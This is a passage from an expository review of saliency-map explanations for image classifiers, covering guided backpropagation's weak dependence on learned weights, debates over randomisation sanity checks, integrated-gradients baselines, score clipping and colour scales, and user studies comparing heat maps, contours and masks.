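$$\mathbb{E}\left[\,w\,\mathbb{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\,\right] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

Here $c$ is the standard deviation of the random weights. Repeating this for every patch approximately rebuilds the photo, whichever class score the method starts from. In the plain gradient, the multipliers from the layer above are negative as often as they are positive, so the patches cancel too and leave only noise. Guided backpropagation removes the negative multipliers, so the patches no longer cancel and the photo stays visible.

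Nie and colleagues confirmed this on a photo of a tabby cat. With 256 random filters, guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the plain gradient produced noise. The filters have to be small because random directions cancel much faster in a small patch than in a whole image. When every unit was connected to the whole photo, guided backpropagation also produced noise. Even with 70,000 such units and a shrunken photo, the result was worse than with 64 small filters.

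In a trained network, guided backpropagation recovers only part of the photo. A random VGG-16 reproduced every fine detail of the cat, while a trained one left out much of the background, because trained filters don't respond to patches that lack certain patterns, such as edges. Nearly all of the effect of training came from the convolutional layers. The map looked almost the same whether the final layers, which combine the features into class scores, were trained or random.

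This explains why the maps depend so little on the class they are meant to explain. Nie and colleagues compared maps for two randomly chosen classes on each of 10,000 ImageNet photos. The plain gradient maps differed much more between classes than the guided backpropagation maps did. They also altered a photo of a panda very slightly, so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed significantly, but the guided backpropagation map barely changed and still showed the panda.

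### Recognising the object is not evidence

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photo of a junco, a small bird, and the guided backpropagation map shows a crisp eye, beak and wing. A viewer who knows that people identify birds by these features may conclude that the classifier used them too. But guided backpropagation could have produced much the same map from a network with random weights. If the map is about equally likely to show the beak whether or not the classifier used it, then seeing the beak in the map is no evidence either way.

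The viewer's mistake is to treat a recognisable part of the photo as a reason for the classifier's answer, even if they read the scores correctly and the map looks minimal. Adebayo and colleagues describe the same risk with edge detectors, which often happen to mark features that seem relevant to the class, and call it confirmation bias.

Boggust and colleagues classify a method's response to changed labels under sensitivity, but viewers also see a recognisable object in the map, which acts as a visual artefact. An insensitive method that produced shapeless noise would be just as useless for debugging, but it would probably mislead fewer people.

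### Hidden signs and black pixels

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) wrote *A Note about* to defend integrated gradients, a method they had helped to develop, in reply to an earlier workshop paper. That paper, *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), reported that random and trained networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly attributed the similarity to two choices in how the researchers had compared the maps.

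The researchers had ignored the signs of the scores. With the signs included, the rank correlation between the original map and a randomised network's map fell to zero. In a signed map of a handwritten 8, parts of the digit switched from positive to negative as the network was randomised, and the marked areas broke into pieces.

The other problem was the black background. Integrated gradients with a black baseline always scores black pixels as zero, and they make up nearly 80 per cent of a typical MNIST image. These shared zeros push up the correlation between maps. If 80 per cent of the pixels are zero in both maps and the rest have unrelated scores, the rank correlation of the magnitudes is still about 0.98.

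When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation of the magnitudes fell to about 0.4 as soon as the top layer was randomised. It fell no further because integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's averaged gradient by the difference between the pixel and the baseline, and that difference is the same for the trained and randomised networks. Two maps made by multiplying the same digit by random numbers had an average correlation of 0.424.

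The reply covers one method and one set of images, and it is not meant to show that integrated gradients can be trusted. Adebayo and colleagues later extended the workshop paper and responded to these criticisms in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, which reports correlations both with and without signs. It also found that the signs changed almost immediately, while the shape of the bird remained visible after several blocks of the network had been randomised. Someone looking at a map of magnitudes would still see the bird, a problem the reply leaves unsolved. Sundararajan and Taly agree that people see the pictures and not the numbers, and that careless displays can lose relevant information.

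### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) directly defended guided backpropagation in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should mark the digit. A map for a random network may mark it too, because even random filters respond to the only thing in the image. The similarity between the two maps would then not show a fault in the saliency method. Many ImageNet photos have the same problem because they show a single, centred object.

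Yona and Greenfeld therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should attend to something that a random one would not single out. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to tell whole digits from halved ones. In another, they added a rectangle or an empty circle to some digit images. They trained one network to identify the added shape and another to identify the digit, and each reached 99 per cent accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the shape for the first network and the digit for the second.

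They also made pairs of small ImageNet photos, such as an espresso next to a baboon. The correct label always came from one group of classes, so the network had to use the espresso and ignore the baboon. The trained network was about 77 per cent accurate. Guided backpropagation marked only the espresso for this network, but marked both photos for a random one.

These results count against the claim that guided backpropagation is independent of the model. They fit better with Nie and colleagues' finding that the method recovers part of the photo and that training influences which part. The evidence is limited, though, because readers have to compare Yona and Greenfeld's example maps by eye. Their tasks are also unusually favourable, since the relevant and irrelevant objects don't overlap.

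Yona and Greenfeld's argument also does little to help someone interpret a guided backpropagation map of an ordinary photo. If the object fills most of the image, the map will show the object whether the method has tracked the classifier's evidence or just redrawn the picture. The viewer can't tell which has happened, even if Yona and Greenfeld are right that the method is not to blame in such cases.

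### Noise passes the test

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, question whether a bigger change under randomisation means a better method. They ran a variant of the deletion test on 1,000 ImageNet photos, blurring the highest-ranked regions instead of blanking them out. Guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients on this test, although it did worse than both on the weight-randomisation test.

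One reason is that SSIM rewards noise. It includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps in a small window, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of pure noise have a covariance of about zero, so they get almost the lowest similarity possible and appear to pass the test perfectly, even though they contain no information about either network. The plain gradient may owe part of its good result to speckle.

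Another reason is that randomising a network from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If these layers don't respond to a patch of lake or grass, no layer above them can use it, so a faithful map will leave it dark before and after randomisation. Areas with strong activations also tend to stay influential when the weights above them are randomised. Binder and colleagues derive a formula for a unit that combines strong and weak activations with random weights. If the two groups are the same size and the strong activations are at least ten times as large as the weak ones, the weak group has about a 3 per cent chance of contributing more.

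Some networks also have skip connections, which carry information around a layer. When Binder and colleagues randomised one layer of such a network, ResNet-34, its class scores remained strongly correlated with the original ones, so a faithful map should hardly change. They conclude that the test can show whether randomisation affects a map, but not which of two methods that pass is better.

This conclusion doesn't overturn the main finding about guided backpropagation. Intact lower layers can't explain maps that look the same after every layer is randomised, as in the bone X-ray example, but Nie and colleagues' explanation, that the method reconstructs the image, can. Doing well on the blurring test is also weak evidence for the method. Blurring the main object in a photo usually lowers the class score, so a map that only outlines the object could do well.

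Researchers still apply the tests to new methods. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) extends them to models that locate objects, and *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) uses cascading randomisation to show that its own method depends on the weights. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) runs the cascading test on maps from its own image classifier and takes the low similarity as a sign that the marked regions are what the model "sees". That conclusion is too strong, because a map of pure noise would also get low similarity. Passing the test rules out one serious fault but doesn't show that the map marks the right regions.

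### Judging maps by eye

Researchers choosing by eye between guided backpropagation and the plain gradient would probably have picked guided backpropagation, even though its maps barely changed when the network's learned weights were randomised. Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022), in *Poly-CAM*, nevertheless call visual inspection the "golden standard" for comparing saliency methods and write that numerical tests should never replace it. They have good reason to distrust the insertion and deletion tests, which feed the classifier images unlike natural photos, but a weakness in those tests doesn't make visual inspection reliable.

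Poly-CAM starts with a coarse map for one class and sharpens it with activations from earlier layers of the network, which hold finer detail. These layers often respond to edges regardless of class, so some of the added sharpness may come from outlines in the photo rather than from more precise evidence for the class. A viewer can't tell the two apart by looking at the finished map.

Visual inspection is more useful when people can compare maps. Someone who sees only the bone X-ray map from the trained network might find it convincing, but the problem is obvious when the map from the random network is next to it. Comparing maps of the same photo for two different classes can also expose the problem. Englebert and colleagues describe a network trained to detect fractures that seemed to rely on the plaster cast. A map that marks the cast and leaves the bone dark is a useful warning if the saliency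 method would have produced a different map for a network that used the bone.

It is still unknown how often people are fooled, because Adebayo and colleagues inspected the maps themselves and did not test other viewers. They wrote only that an analyst could conceivably take integrated gradients maps from a network trained on random labels as legitimate. Researchers could test this directly by showing people one map at a time, from either a trained or a random network, and asking whether the network had learned anything. People shown guided backpropagation maps like the bone X-ray pair should do little better than guessing.

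## How baselines, clipping and colour scales change what a map shows

Two people can run the same saliency method on the same photo and classifier and get maps that highlight different things, because they chose different settings or drew identical scores in different ways. Integrated gradients is a good example of both. Its user has to choose a baseline image, and a few of its scores are usually so much larger than the rest that the map can look very different depending on how the scores are drawn.

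### The baseline in the formula

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced the method in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. It starts from a baseline, an image that stands for the absence of evidence, and fades it step by step into the real photo. At each step it takes the gradient of the class score. A pixel's importance score is its average gradient over the whole fade, multiplied by the difference between the pixel and the baseline:

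$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ in the photo, $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline, $f$ is the class score, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (only the baseline) to 1 (only the photo).

Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, plotted the class score of Inception V4, a large image classifier, during the fade. It climbed early and then flattened. The plain gradient measures only the flat end, while adding up the gradients captures the climb. It also gives the scores a meaningful total, a property called completeness:

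$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

The map therefore takes the difference between the classifier's outputs for the photo and the baseline and divides it among the pixels. If a pixel has the same value in both images, the factor $x_i - x'_i$ is zero, so its importance score is also zero, however strongly the classifier responds to it.

### A fracture that scores zero

In the X-ray example from Boggust and colleagues, the baseline and the fracture's pixels are both black. An invented model with two inputs shows which pixels are assigned the fracture's importance. It detects a dark line in bright bone by subtracting the line's brightness from that of the bone beside it, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. If the bone is 0.8 and the line is 0, the output is 0.8. For an image of one even shade, the output is 0.

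The gradient is 1 for the bone and −1 for the line at every step of the fade, which makes the scores easy to work out:

| Baseline | Score of the bone | Score of the line | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0.8 − 0) × 1 = 0.8 | (0 − 0) × (−1) = 0 | 0.8 |
| Mid-grey | (0.8 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.3 | (0 − 0.5) × (−1) = 0.5 | 0.8 |
| White | (0.8 − 1) × 1 = −0.2 | (0 − 1) × (−1) = 1.0 | 0.8 |

With the black baseline, a radiologist would see the bone bright and the fracture dark, and could conclude that the model had overlooked the fracture. With the white baseline, the fracture accounts for more than the whole output. All three maps satisfy completeness, so checking the total does not reveal the problem. Averaging the black and white results, much as XRAI combines the two baselines, gives the same scores as the mid-grey baseline.

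*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) shows the effect on real photographs, where two baselines produced diverging maps for the classifier VGG-16.

The method's inventors accepted this zero because a method should not mark what is absent, and the baseline defines absence. But black does not mean absence in an X-ray. Sturmfels and colleagues give a similar example from health records. A patient with a blood sugar level of 0 would be dying, but an all-zeros baseline gives that reading no importance.

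The radiologist whom Boggust and colleagues interviewed worried that a software vendor might not set such parameters properly, because researchers usually tune them on images unlike medical scans. A viewer can't detect the problem from the map unless it includes a note of the baseline.

### Other baselines and their costs

Any single colour has the same blind spot. In one of the photos that Sturmfels and colleagues used, the black parts of a killer whale stayed dark with a black baseline, and another colour would only have moved the gap elsewhere. They compared several baselines that vary from pixel to pixel:

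| Baseline | How it works | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum distance | Sets each pixel to the valid value farthest from its value in the photo | Carries a lot of information about the photo, so it doesn't represent absence |
| Blur | Replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its surroundings | Favours fine detail and may give little importance to pixels that resemble their neighbours |
| Uniform noise | Gives each pixel a random value | Some pixels match the photo by chance and go dark |
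| Gaussian noise | Adds random noise to the photo | Has the same chance matches, and the user must choose the noise level |
| Training images | Averages the scores over many real images | Needs more samples before the scores settle |

A blurred baseline would let the map show the thin fracture, because a black line differs from its blurred copy. But the middle of a large dark area hardly changes when blurred, so the map might show only the area's outline. Viewers could then conclude that the model had responded to the area's shape.

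Averaging over many noise images removes most of the chance matches but takes more computing time. Expected gradients, which averages over training images instead, also takes more time, and *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) reports that it often overestimates the importance of irrelevant background.

Sturmfels and colleagues compared the baselines using a form of the deletion test on 1,000 correctly classified photos, but did not name a best one. Training images and uniform noise did better than most other baselines. The blurred baseline also did well, especially when the test hid pixels by blurring them. The test may therefore favour a baseline that represents missing pixels the same way the test does.

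Choosing a baseline by eye is also risky, as an experiment with altered pictures of handwritten digits shows. The brightness of a patch in the top left corner revealed the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9, and the network relied heavily on it. A smoothed edge detector traced the digit, which is what people expect to see, while expected gradients correctly marked the corner. For the digit 0, integrated gradients with a black baseline would give the patch a score of zero because it is black, even though it is the network's evidence for a 0.

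### One extreme score

Even when the scores are fixed, the way a map is drawn can hide most of them. Suppose six pixels have the scores 1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 200, and the screen displays brightness from 0 to 255. The table shows four ways to draw these scores.

| Score | No clipping | Capped at 40 | Capped at 8 | Logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 32 | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 13 | 64 | 33 |
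| 4 | 5 | 26 | 128 | 67 |
| 6 | 8 | 38 | 191 | 86 |
| 8 | 10 | 51 | 255 | 100 |
| 200 | 255 | 255 | 255 | 255 |

Without clipping, the score of 200 sets the scale, and the next-highest score, 8, gets a brightness of 10. In their 2019 paper on displaying scores, Sundararajan and colleagues describe this brightness as indistinguishable from black, so the viewer would see a single bright dot. A cap of 40 makes the score of 8 visible. A cap of 8 makes all the small scores visible, but it also makes the scores of 8 and 200 look equally important.

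The fireboat map described earlier had similar proportions. To show 75 per cent of the total importance, the display had to include pixels whose scores were only a twenty-fifth of the highest. Clipping at the 99th percentile reduced this ratio from 25 to 5, which made those pixels visible but hid any differences among the top 1 per cent of pixels.

A logarithmic scale keeps the order of all the scores but not their proportions. *Explainable AI Algorithms for Vibration Data-based Fault Detection* (2022) caps the colour scale for Grad-CAM and LIME at the 95th percentile and draws layer-wise relevance propagation on a logarithmic scale. Differences in brightness between these maps therefore partly reflect the different scales.

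### Four principles for drawing scores

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed four principles, including the two described earlier, graphical integrity and morphological clarity. Each corrects a particular fault in the usual displays:

| Principle | Fault it corrects | Proposed fix |
|---|---|---|
| Graphical integrity | Brightness misstates the proportions between scores, or positive and negative scores look alike | A linear brightness scale, with green for positive scores and red for negative ones |
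| Coverage | Most of the total importance lies in pixels too dark to see | Clipping the highest scores |
| Morphological clarity | Small holes and stray specks obscure the shape of the marked features | Filling the holes and removing the specks |
| Layer separation | The map covers the photo, or viewers can't match the two | A switch between map and photo, or outlines around the important regions |

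Graphical integrity is hard to achieve even with a linear scale, because people do not perceive brightness linearly. A pixel with twice the value does not look exactly twice as bright.

Adding negative scores can also create clutter. In the fireboat map, negative pixels always appeared alongside positive ones, probably because the network detects edges and the two signs fall on either side of an edge. But sometimes a whole feature counts against the class, and viewers then need to see it. The paper recommends showing experts both signs at first and hiding the negative scores only if they prove redundant. Ignoring signs altogether can make maps from very different networks look alike, as the randomisation tests showed.

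Overlays can reverse which of two areas looks more important. Suppose an overlay mixes a greyscale map and a photo in equal parts. A white cloud (photo brightness 1.0) with a map brightness of 0.3 will appear at 0.65, and a black tyre (photo brightness 0) with a map brightness of 0.9 will appear at 0.45. The cloud looks brighter although the tyre's map brightness is three times as high. Turning the photo grey, as the 2019 paper did at first, keeps its colours from being confused with the map's but doesn't remove this effect.

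Outlines leave the photo visible, but they don't show which parts of an outlined region scored highest. To make them, a program groups touching pixels with non-zero scores into regions, adds up the scores in each region, and draws only the borders of the regions with the highest totals. Zhao and colleagues later tested how people react to heat maps, contours and masks.

### What five ophthalmologists preferred

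To test whether the fixes helped, Sundararajan and colleagues recruited five ophthalmologists. Each doctor first graded a retinal photograph for diabetic retinopathy without a map, then saw two renderings of the same integrated gradients scores side by side, in random order, and chose the one that better supported their evaluation. Doctors could also explain their choice, for example by saying that a rendering missed important features or highlighted irrelevant ones. Two of the five doctors judged each photograph.

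| Comparison | Photographs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Unclipped map or clipped map | 87 | Doctors preferred the unclipped map about 2 to 1 |
| Clipped map or outlines | 51 | Doctors preferred the outlines about 2 to 1 |

So the earlier photograph, for which both doctors preferred the clipped map, was not typical. The unclipped maps missed important features more often, and the clipped maps more often highlighted irrelevant ones. Once a map showed the essential features, doctors didn't find it helpful to see more.

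The study probably clipped scores too strongly, as the paper concludes. It capped them at the 95th percentile, which puts about one pixel in twenty at full brightness, compared with one in a hundred in the fireboat example. It also set scores below the 30th percentile to zero. The paper suggests giving viewers a slider to control how much to reveal.

Doctors preferred the outlines to the clipped maps, even though the outlines missed features more often. In 31 of the 36 judgements against outlines, the doctor said the outline had missed something important. The step that removes specks probably caused these misses, because it can remove small features along with the noise. The study did not test whether doctors would also prefer outlines to unclipped maps.

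A clipped map of one photograph highlighted a notch in the image, which is not a sign of disease. The paper suggests that the model may have learned to use the notch because some makes of camera had taken more of the photographs of certain cases. A doctor looking for signs of disease might prefer a map that hides the notch, but a developer would want to know about it. The measured preferences are less certain than the error bars suggest, because the statistics treat every judgement as independent although the judgements came from only five people.

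### Do people read dark or light as more?

Most experiments on how people read colour scales use ordinary data graphics. In *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations* (2019), Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues showed people coloured grids of invented data on alien animal sightings. Participants used a legend to decide whether there were more sightings early or late in the day. Dark colours stood for more sightings in some trials and fewer in others.

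People interpreted the grids better when darker colours represented larger values. This held on both black and white backgrounds as long as the colours did not seem to vary in opacity. When they did, people also tended to read more opaque areas as larger values. Schloss and colleagues found that these two tendencies agree on a light background, where dark colours look more opaque, but conflict on a dark one. *Unifying Effects of Direct and Relational Associations for Visual Communication* (2022) adds that the opacity tendency can be the stronger of the two when they conflict, so that people read lighter colours as larger values.

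A map that fades from white for important pixels to black for unimportant ones should therefore be fairly hard to misread on a black background, because the important pixels look solid and the others seem to blend into it. Viridis, which runs from dark purple for low values to bright yellow for high ones, is easier to misread on a white page, because viewers may expect purple to mark the higher values. The shape of the pattern may help, since people also expect something that looks like a hot spot to have high values. But in earlier work that the 2022 paper describes, people still expected darker colours to mean higher values unless the hot spot was very noticeable.

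Newer experiments suggest that legends that go against expectations cause more trouble outside the laboratory. In *Divided Attention Amplifies the Importance of Expectation-Aligned Visualization Design*, Kim, Chinni and colleagues (2026) had some participants do the alien-animal task while watching for phone messages that mentioned pets. Such legends slowed these participants and reduced their accuracy more than they did for people doing only one task. When viewing time was short, the distracted participants more often failed to answer. A doctor who glances at a saliency map between other tasks may have similar trouble, though the experiment didn't test saliency maps.

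Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss (2026), in *Understanding the opaque-is-more bias and saturated-is-more bias for colormap data visualizations*, also found that people expect more saturated colours to represent larger quantities when lightness is held constant.

Rainbow scales such as jet fit these expectations poorly. Jet runs from dark blue through cyan and yellow to dark red, getting lighter and then darker again, so the least and most important pixels are both dark and can look alike in a greyscale print. *CMasher* (2020), which introduces a set of scientific colour scales, accepts that jet makes neighbouring values easy to distinguish but argues that other scales can do this without giving false information. It bases this argument on an analysis of the colours, not an experiment with viewers. *FM-G-CAM* (2023) also recommends viridis over jet for saliency maps, but presents this as an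 opinion.

### Colour scales tested on saliency maps

Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies and found only two that varied the display of saliency maps. In one, radiologists diagnosed bone fractures more accurately with ordinary heat maps than with maps that used red and blue to show whether a fracture was present, but only the less experienced radiologists benefited.

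In the other study, *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang and colleagues (2021) tested a jet overlay. They worried that jet's colours would interfere with those of the photo and that unimportant regions would still attract attention, so they also tested a version that blurred those regions. Müller reports that participants performed equally well with both. This doesn't show that jet avoids creating false impressions, since the blurred version differed in several ways and the study did not ask people to read the scores.

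Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *See What I Mean?*, tested colour scales more directly. They recruited 455 people online and showed each 16 images with saliency maps. The maps used three scales: blue-white-red, the softer blue-to-red Coolwarm, and Cividis, designed for people with colour-vision deficiency. Participants judged whether the classifier's answer was correct and rated their confidence, effort and efficiency.

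Accuracy was 51.4 per cent, barely above chance. The 78 participants with impaired vision, most of them colour-blind, were about as accurate as the others but reported lower confidence and more effort. The gap in how efficient the two groups felt was smallest with the blue-white-red colour scale, at 0.25, where 0 means no difference. Cividis is meant to help colour-blind people but did not close the gap, which was 0.52 with that scale and 0.69 with Coolwarm.

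Labarta and colleagues conclude that colour scales affect people's experience but not their performance. Their reported tests do not support the claim about performance, because they compare people with and without impaired vision within each scale, not one scale with another. Everyone's accuracy was also close to chance, so a difference between scales would have been hard to detect. The task may be part of the problem, because someone could read every colour correctly and still not know whether the classifier was right. Asking which of two marked regions had the higher score, and by how much, would have tested the scales more directly.

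## An experiment on heat maps, contours and masks

Labarta and colleagues varied only the colours of their heat maps, whereas Zhao and colleagues drew importance scores as heat maps, contour lines or masks. Zhao and colleagues recorded how readily people agreed that a map fitted an object in the photo.

Zhao and colleagues divide a viewer's reasoning into three steps. The viewer picks out the important features of the photo and the marked areas of the map, compares the two, and predicts what the model will do. If the marked areas cover most of a beagle, for example, the viewer may expect the answer "beagle" even when the model's answer is "grass". The experiment studied only the second step, the comparison.

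### Nine versions of each map

A mask shows only the pixels that score above a threshold. The contour display had five lines, each joining points with the same score, like the height lines on a hiking map. The heat map coloured every pixel on a continuous scale that ran through red to yellow, with brighter colours for higher scores.

Each type of display has settings. For a mask, the setting is the threshold, and for contours it is the score at which the lowest line starts. A heat map has two cut-offs, $p_0$ and $p_1$, which determine how far along the colour scale a normalised score $t$ falls:

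$$b(t) = \begin{cases} 0 & t \le p_0 \\ \dfrac{t - p_0}{p_1 - p_0} & p_0 < t \le p_1 \\ 1 & t > p_1 \end{cases}$$

With cut-offs of 0.2 and 0.6, a score of 0.4 gets the middle colour and a score of 0.7 gets the brightest. Setting both cut-offs to the same value turns the heat map into a mask.

In each trial, a participant saw a photo with one object outlined, next to a grid of nine versions of the same map. All nine used the same type of display, with settings spread across the whole possible range. The participant selected every version that captured the object, or none. In early trials, Zhao and colleagues had shown one version at a time, but the answers varied widely and depended strongly on the order of the versions.

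The instructions gave three criteria for a good fit:

1. The marked regions cover most of the object.
2. The marked regions are mostly limited to the object.
3. The marked regions cover the object's most characteristic parts.

The 90 participants were 41 college students and 49 people recruited online who had at least an undergraduate degree. Thirty people saw only heat maps, thirty only contours and thirty only masks. Each person completed 60 trials, for a total of 5,400 trials and 48,600 choices.

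Zhao and colleagues made the maps by applying Grad-CAM to a ResNet-50 classifier. For each photo, they computed maps for the classifier's five most likely labels, added one for the correct label if the classifier had got it wrong, and dropped near-duplicates. A participant could therefore be comparing the outline of one object with a map that explained a different label. A poor fit was not necessarily a fault in the map, though this doesn't matter for a study of how people judge fit.

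### Maps that cover too much or too little

Zhao and colleagues wanted maps that people might disagree about, so they selected three kinds of imperfect fit. They turned each map into a region $S$ by keeping the pixels that scored above the midpoint between the map's lowest and highest scores. They then compared it with the object's outline $G$ using two measures that Boggust and others had proposed in 2022:

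$$\text{ground-truth coverage} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|G|}, \qquad \text{saliency coverage} = \frac{|S \cap G|}{|S|}$$

Ground-truth coverage is the share of the object that the map marks, and saliency coverage is the share of the marked region that lies on the object. An overestimating map has ground-truth coverage of at least 0.75 and saliency coverage of at most 0.25. An underestimating map has ground-truth coverage of at most 0.25 and saliency coverage of at least 0.75. A partially aligned map has both values between 0.35 and 0.65.

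In an invented example, the black sheep covers 100 small squares of the photo:

| Map | Squares marked | Marked squares on the sheep | Ground-truth coverage | Saliency coverage | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimating | 400 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Underestimating | 25 | 25 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Partially aligned | 100 | 50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The overestimating and underestimating maps have the same region overlap, or IoU, although one buries the sheep in a large blob and the other marks only a small part of it. The three measures are related by

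$$\frac{1}{\text{IoU}} = \frac{1}{\text{ground-truth coverage}} + \frac{1}{\text{saliency coverage}} - 1$$

So no overestimating or underestimating map in the study could have an IoU above 0.25, and partially aligned maps ranged from about 0.21 to 0.48. The results therefore apply to poor and moderate fits.

### How the display changed people's judgement

For each trial, Zhao and colleagues counted how many of the nine versions the participant accepted. They then fitted a linear model to see how this number changed with IoU, the type of display and the other features of the map.

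| Display | Increase in accepted versions per unit of IoU | Accepted versions of overestimating maps |
|---|---|---|
| Contours | 8.53 | 4.24 |
| Heat map | 7.96 | 3.90 |
| Mask | 4.36 | 2.63 |

When IoU, which runs from 0 to 1, rose from 0.1 to 0.4, people accepted about 2.6 more versions with contours, 2.4 more with heat maps and 1.3 more with masks. Contours and heat maps did not differ significantly. The type of display had no significant effect on its own, as one would expect if people reject a map that misses the object, however it is displayed. Its effect depended on both the IoU and the type of fit.

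Zhao and colleagues propose that contours and heat maps let people discount weakly marked areas, which a mask shows just like the strongest ones. One map of a polar bear had bright regions on the upper and lower body and a darker gap at the waist. A participant who saw heat maps accepted six versions, apparently ignoring the faint area around the bear and tolerating the gap. A participant who saw masks accepted only three, perhaps because the bear looked cut in two.

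The experiment does not show that people would reject a well-chosen mask. A mask with a threshold near 0 covers almost the whole photo, and one with a threshold near 1 covers almost nothing, so several of the nine masks were likely to fail with any map. A contour display that starts at a low score still has lines around the peak. The steeper slopes may mean that contours and heat maps tolerate a badly chosen setting better, which is useful to know because software often chooses the setting automatically.

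Contours may require more mental effort than heat maps. In a questionnaire after the trials, people who had seen contours rated their mental effort at 5.6 on average, compared with 4.97 for heat maps. The margin of error on each average was 0.468, so the two ranges overlap, and the difference may be small or due to chance.

### Why viewers forgave excess

On average, participants accepted 3.59 of the nine versions of an overestimating map and 2.41 of an underestimating one. The preference for overestimating maps was strongest with contours and heat maps. One participant accepted eight contour versions of a map that spread well beyond a small patch of hay, and another accepted three versions of a map that marked too little of a teddy bear. Zhao and colleagues conclude that people accept an imperfect fit as long as the map covers the object.

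This conclusion is probably right, but the experiment's instructions may have exaggerated the effect. They rewarded coverage twice, under the first and third criteria, and penalised excess only once. Other instructions could have pushed people the other way. The user study for *MorphoSHAP* (2026), a saliency method that scores regions of an image, asked participants to choose maps that marked the relevant pixels without being too broad to be informative.

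The threshold settings may also have favoured overestimating maps, because Zhao and colleagues sorted the maps at a single threshold but showed them at many. Raising the threshold can trim an overestimating map until it fits the object, but lowering it can extend an underestimating map only into areas with some importance. Grad-CAM gives a score of zero wherever the evidence doesn't favour the class, so no threshold can restore those parts of the object. Participants tended to accept overestimating maps at higher thresholds, where some of the maps may no longer have covered too much.

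Better evidence comes from an experiment with plain rectangles, which don't depend on adjustable scores. *Humans disagree with the IoU for measuring object detector localization error* (2022) describes four surveys with more than 70 participants in total, who judged boxes drawn around objects in photos. The researchers matched the IoU of boxes that were too large and boxes that were too small. At an IoU of 0.5, for example, the large box has twice the area of the correct one, and the small box has half. People preferred the large box at IoUs of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, for small, medium and large objects. At 0.9, where the boxes looked nearly the same, most had no preference or chose the large one.

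The surveys also tested boxes that were the right size but too far to one side. For objects with a distinct front and back, people preferred the box that included the front. This suggests that they care about the part that helps them recognise the object as well as the area covered. The participants came from research groups and the researchers' own circles, and a box does not show what a model used. But the preference for covering too much over covering too little does not seem to depend on Grad-CAM or on Zhao and colleagues' instructions.

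The preference works against minimality. When a classifier recognises a sheep by its head alone, the minimal map marks only the head, and viewers who judge the map by how well it fits the whole sheep would tend to reject it in favour of a large blob. A designer who chose displays by how many viewers accept them would therefore move towards maps that mark more than the classifier needed.

However, an overestimating map is not necessarily less minimal. Minimality depends on which features were necessary to the model, and the extra area may contain some of them even though it lies outside the object's outline, which the study uses to define its categories. For example, a classifier may recognise a sink by its faucet.

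### Simple scores and complicated shapes

Viewers more often accepted maps with a simple distribution of scores. Zhao and colleagues measured this with entropy, which they describe as the variation of saliency levels within a map. This seems to differ from the earlier entropy measure of complexity, which depends on how the total score is divided among the pixels. A map in which half the pixels score 1 and the other half 0 has 1 bit of entropy, while a map with ten equally common levels has 3.3 bits. The two-level map is simple but not sparse, since it marks half the photo.

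The evidence from the number of accepted versions is weak. The estimated effect of entropy was −0.479 with a margin of 0.801, so it could be zero or positive. But entropy interacted significantly with the type of fit, and its effect was clearest for overestimating maps. One participant accepted only two versions of a high-entropy map that covered a rose hip and the complicated pattern around it. A low-entropy map that covered a bird and too much of its surroundings got six acceptances.

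A separate analysis of the individual choices gave much firmer results. Each additional unit of entropy reduced the odds of acceptance by about 87 per cent for masks and 84 per cent for contours.

People may find simple maps clearer, but the result could also arise because a simple map looks much the same at every setting in the nine-version grid. If a map had only zeros and ones, all nine masks would be identical, so anyone who accepted one should accept them all. A map with many levels changes from version to version, and only a few versions may fit. Zhao and colleagues partly explain the effect of entropy this way. The result therefore doesn't establish that people prefer a simple map to a complicated one when each has its best setting.

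The result for the object's shape went against expectation. Psychologists had found that complicated shapes take longer to process and are harder to remember, so Zhao and colleagues thought that simple shapes would be easier to judge. They measured simplicity as

$$\text{simplicity} = \frac{\text{perimeter of the convex hull}}{\text{perimeter of the object}}$$

The convex hull is the outline a rubber band would make if stretched around the object. A square has a simplicity of 1, and a plus sign made of five equal squares has a simplicity of 0.80.

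The object's shape did not change the effect of either the display or the type of fit. But the more complicated the object was, the more versions people accepted. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this. People may be less strict when an exact fit looks impossible, as when a soft Grad-CAM blob would have to follow a chair's legs. Or complicated objects may more often have a distinctive part, such as an animal's head, that satisfies the third criterion by itself. Asking participants to mark the part of the object that decided their answer would help distinguish these explanations.

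### Predicting which displays people will accept

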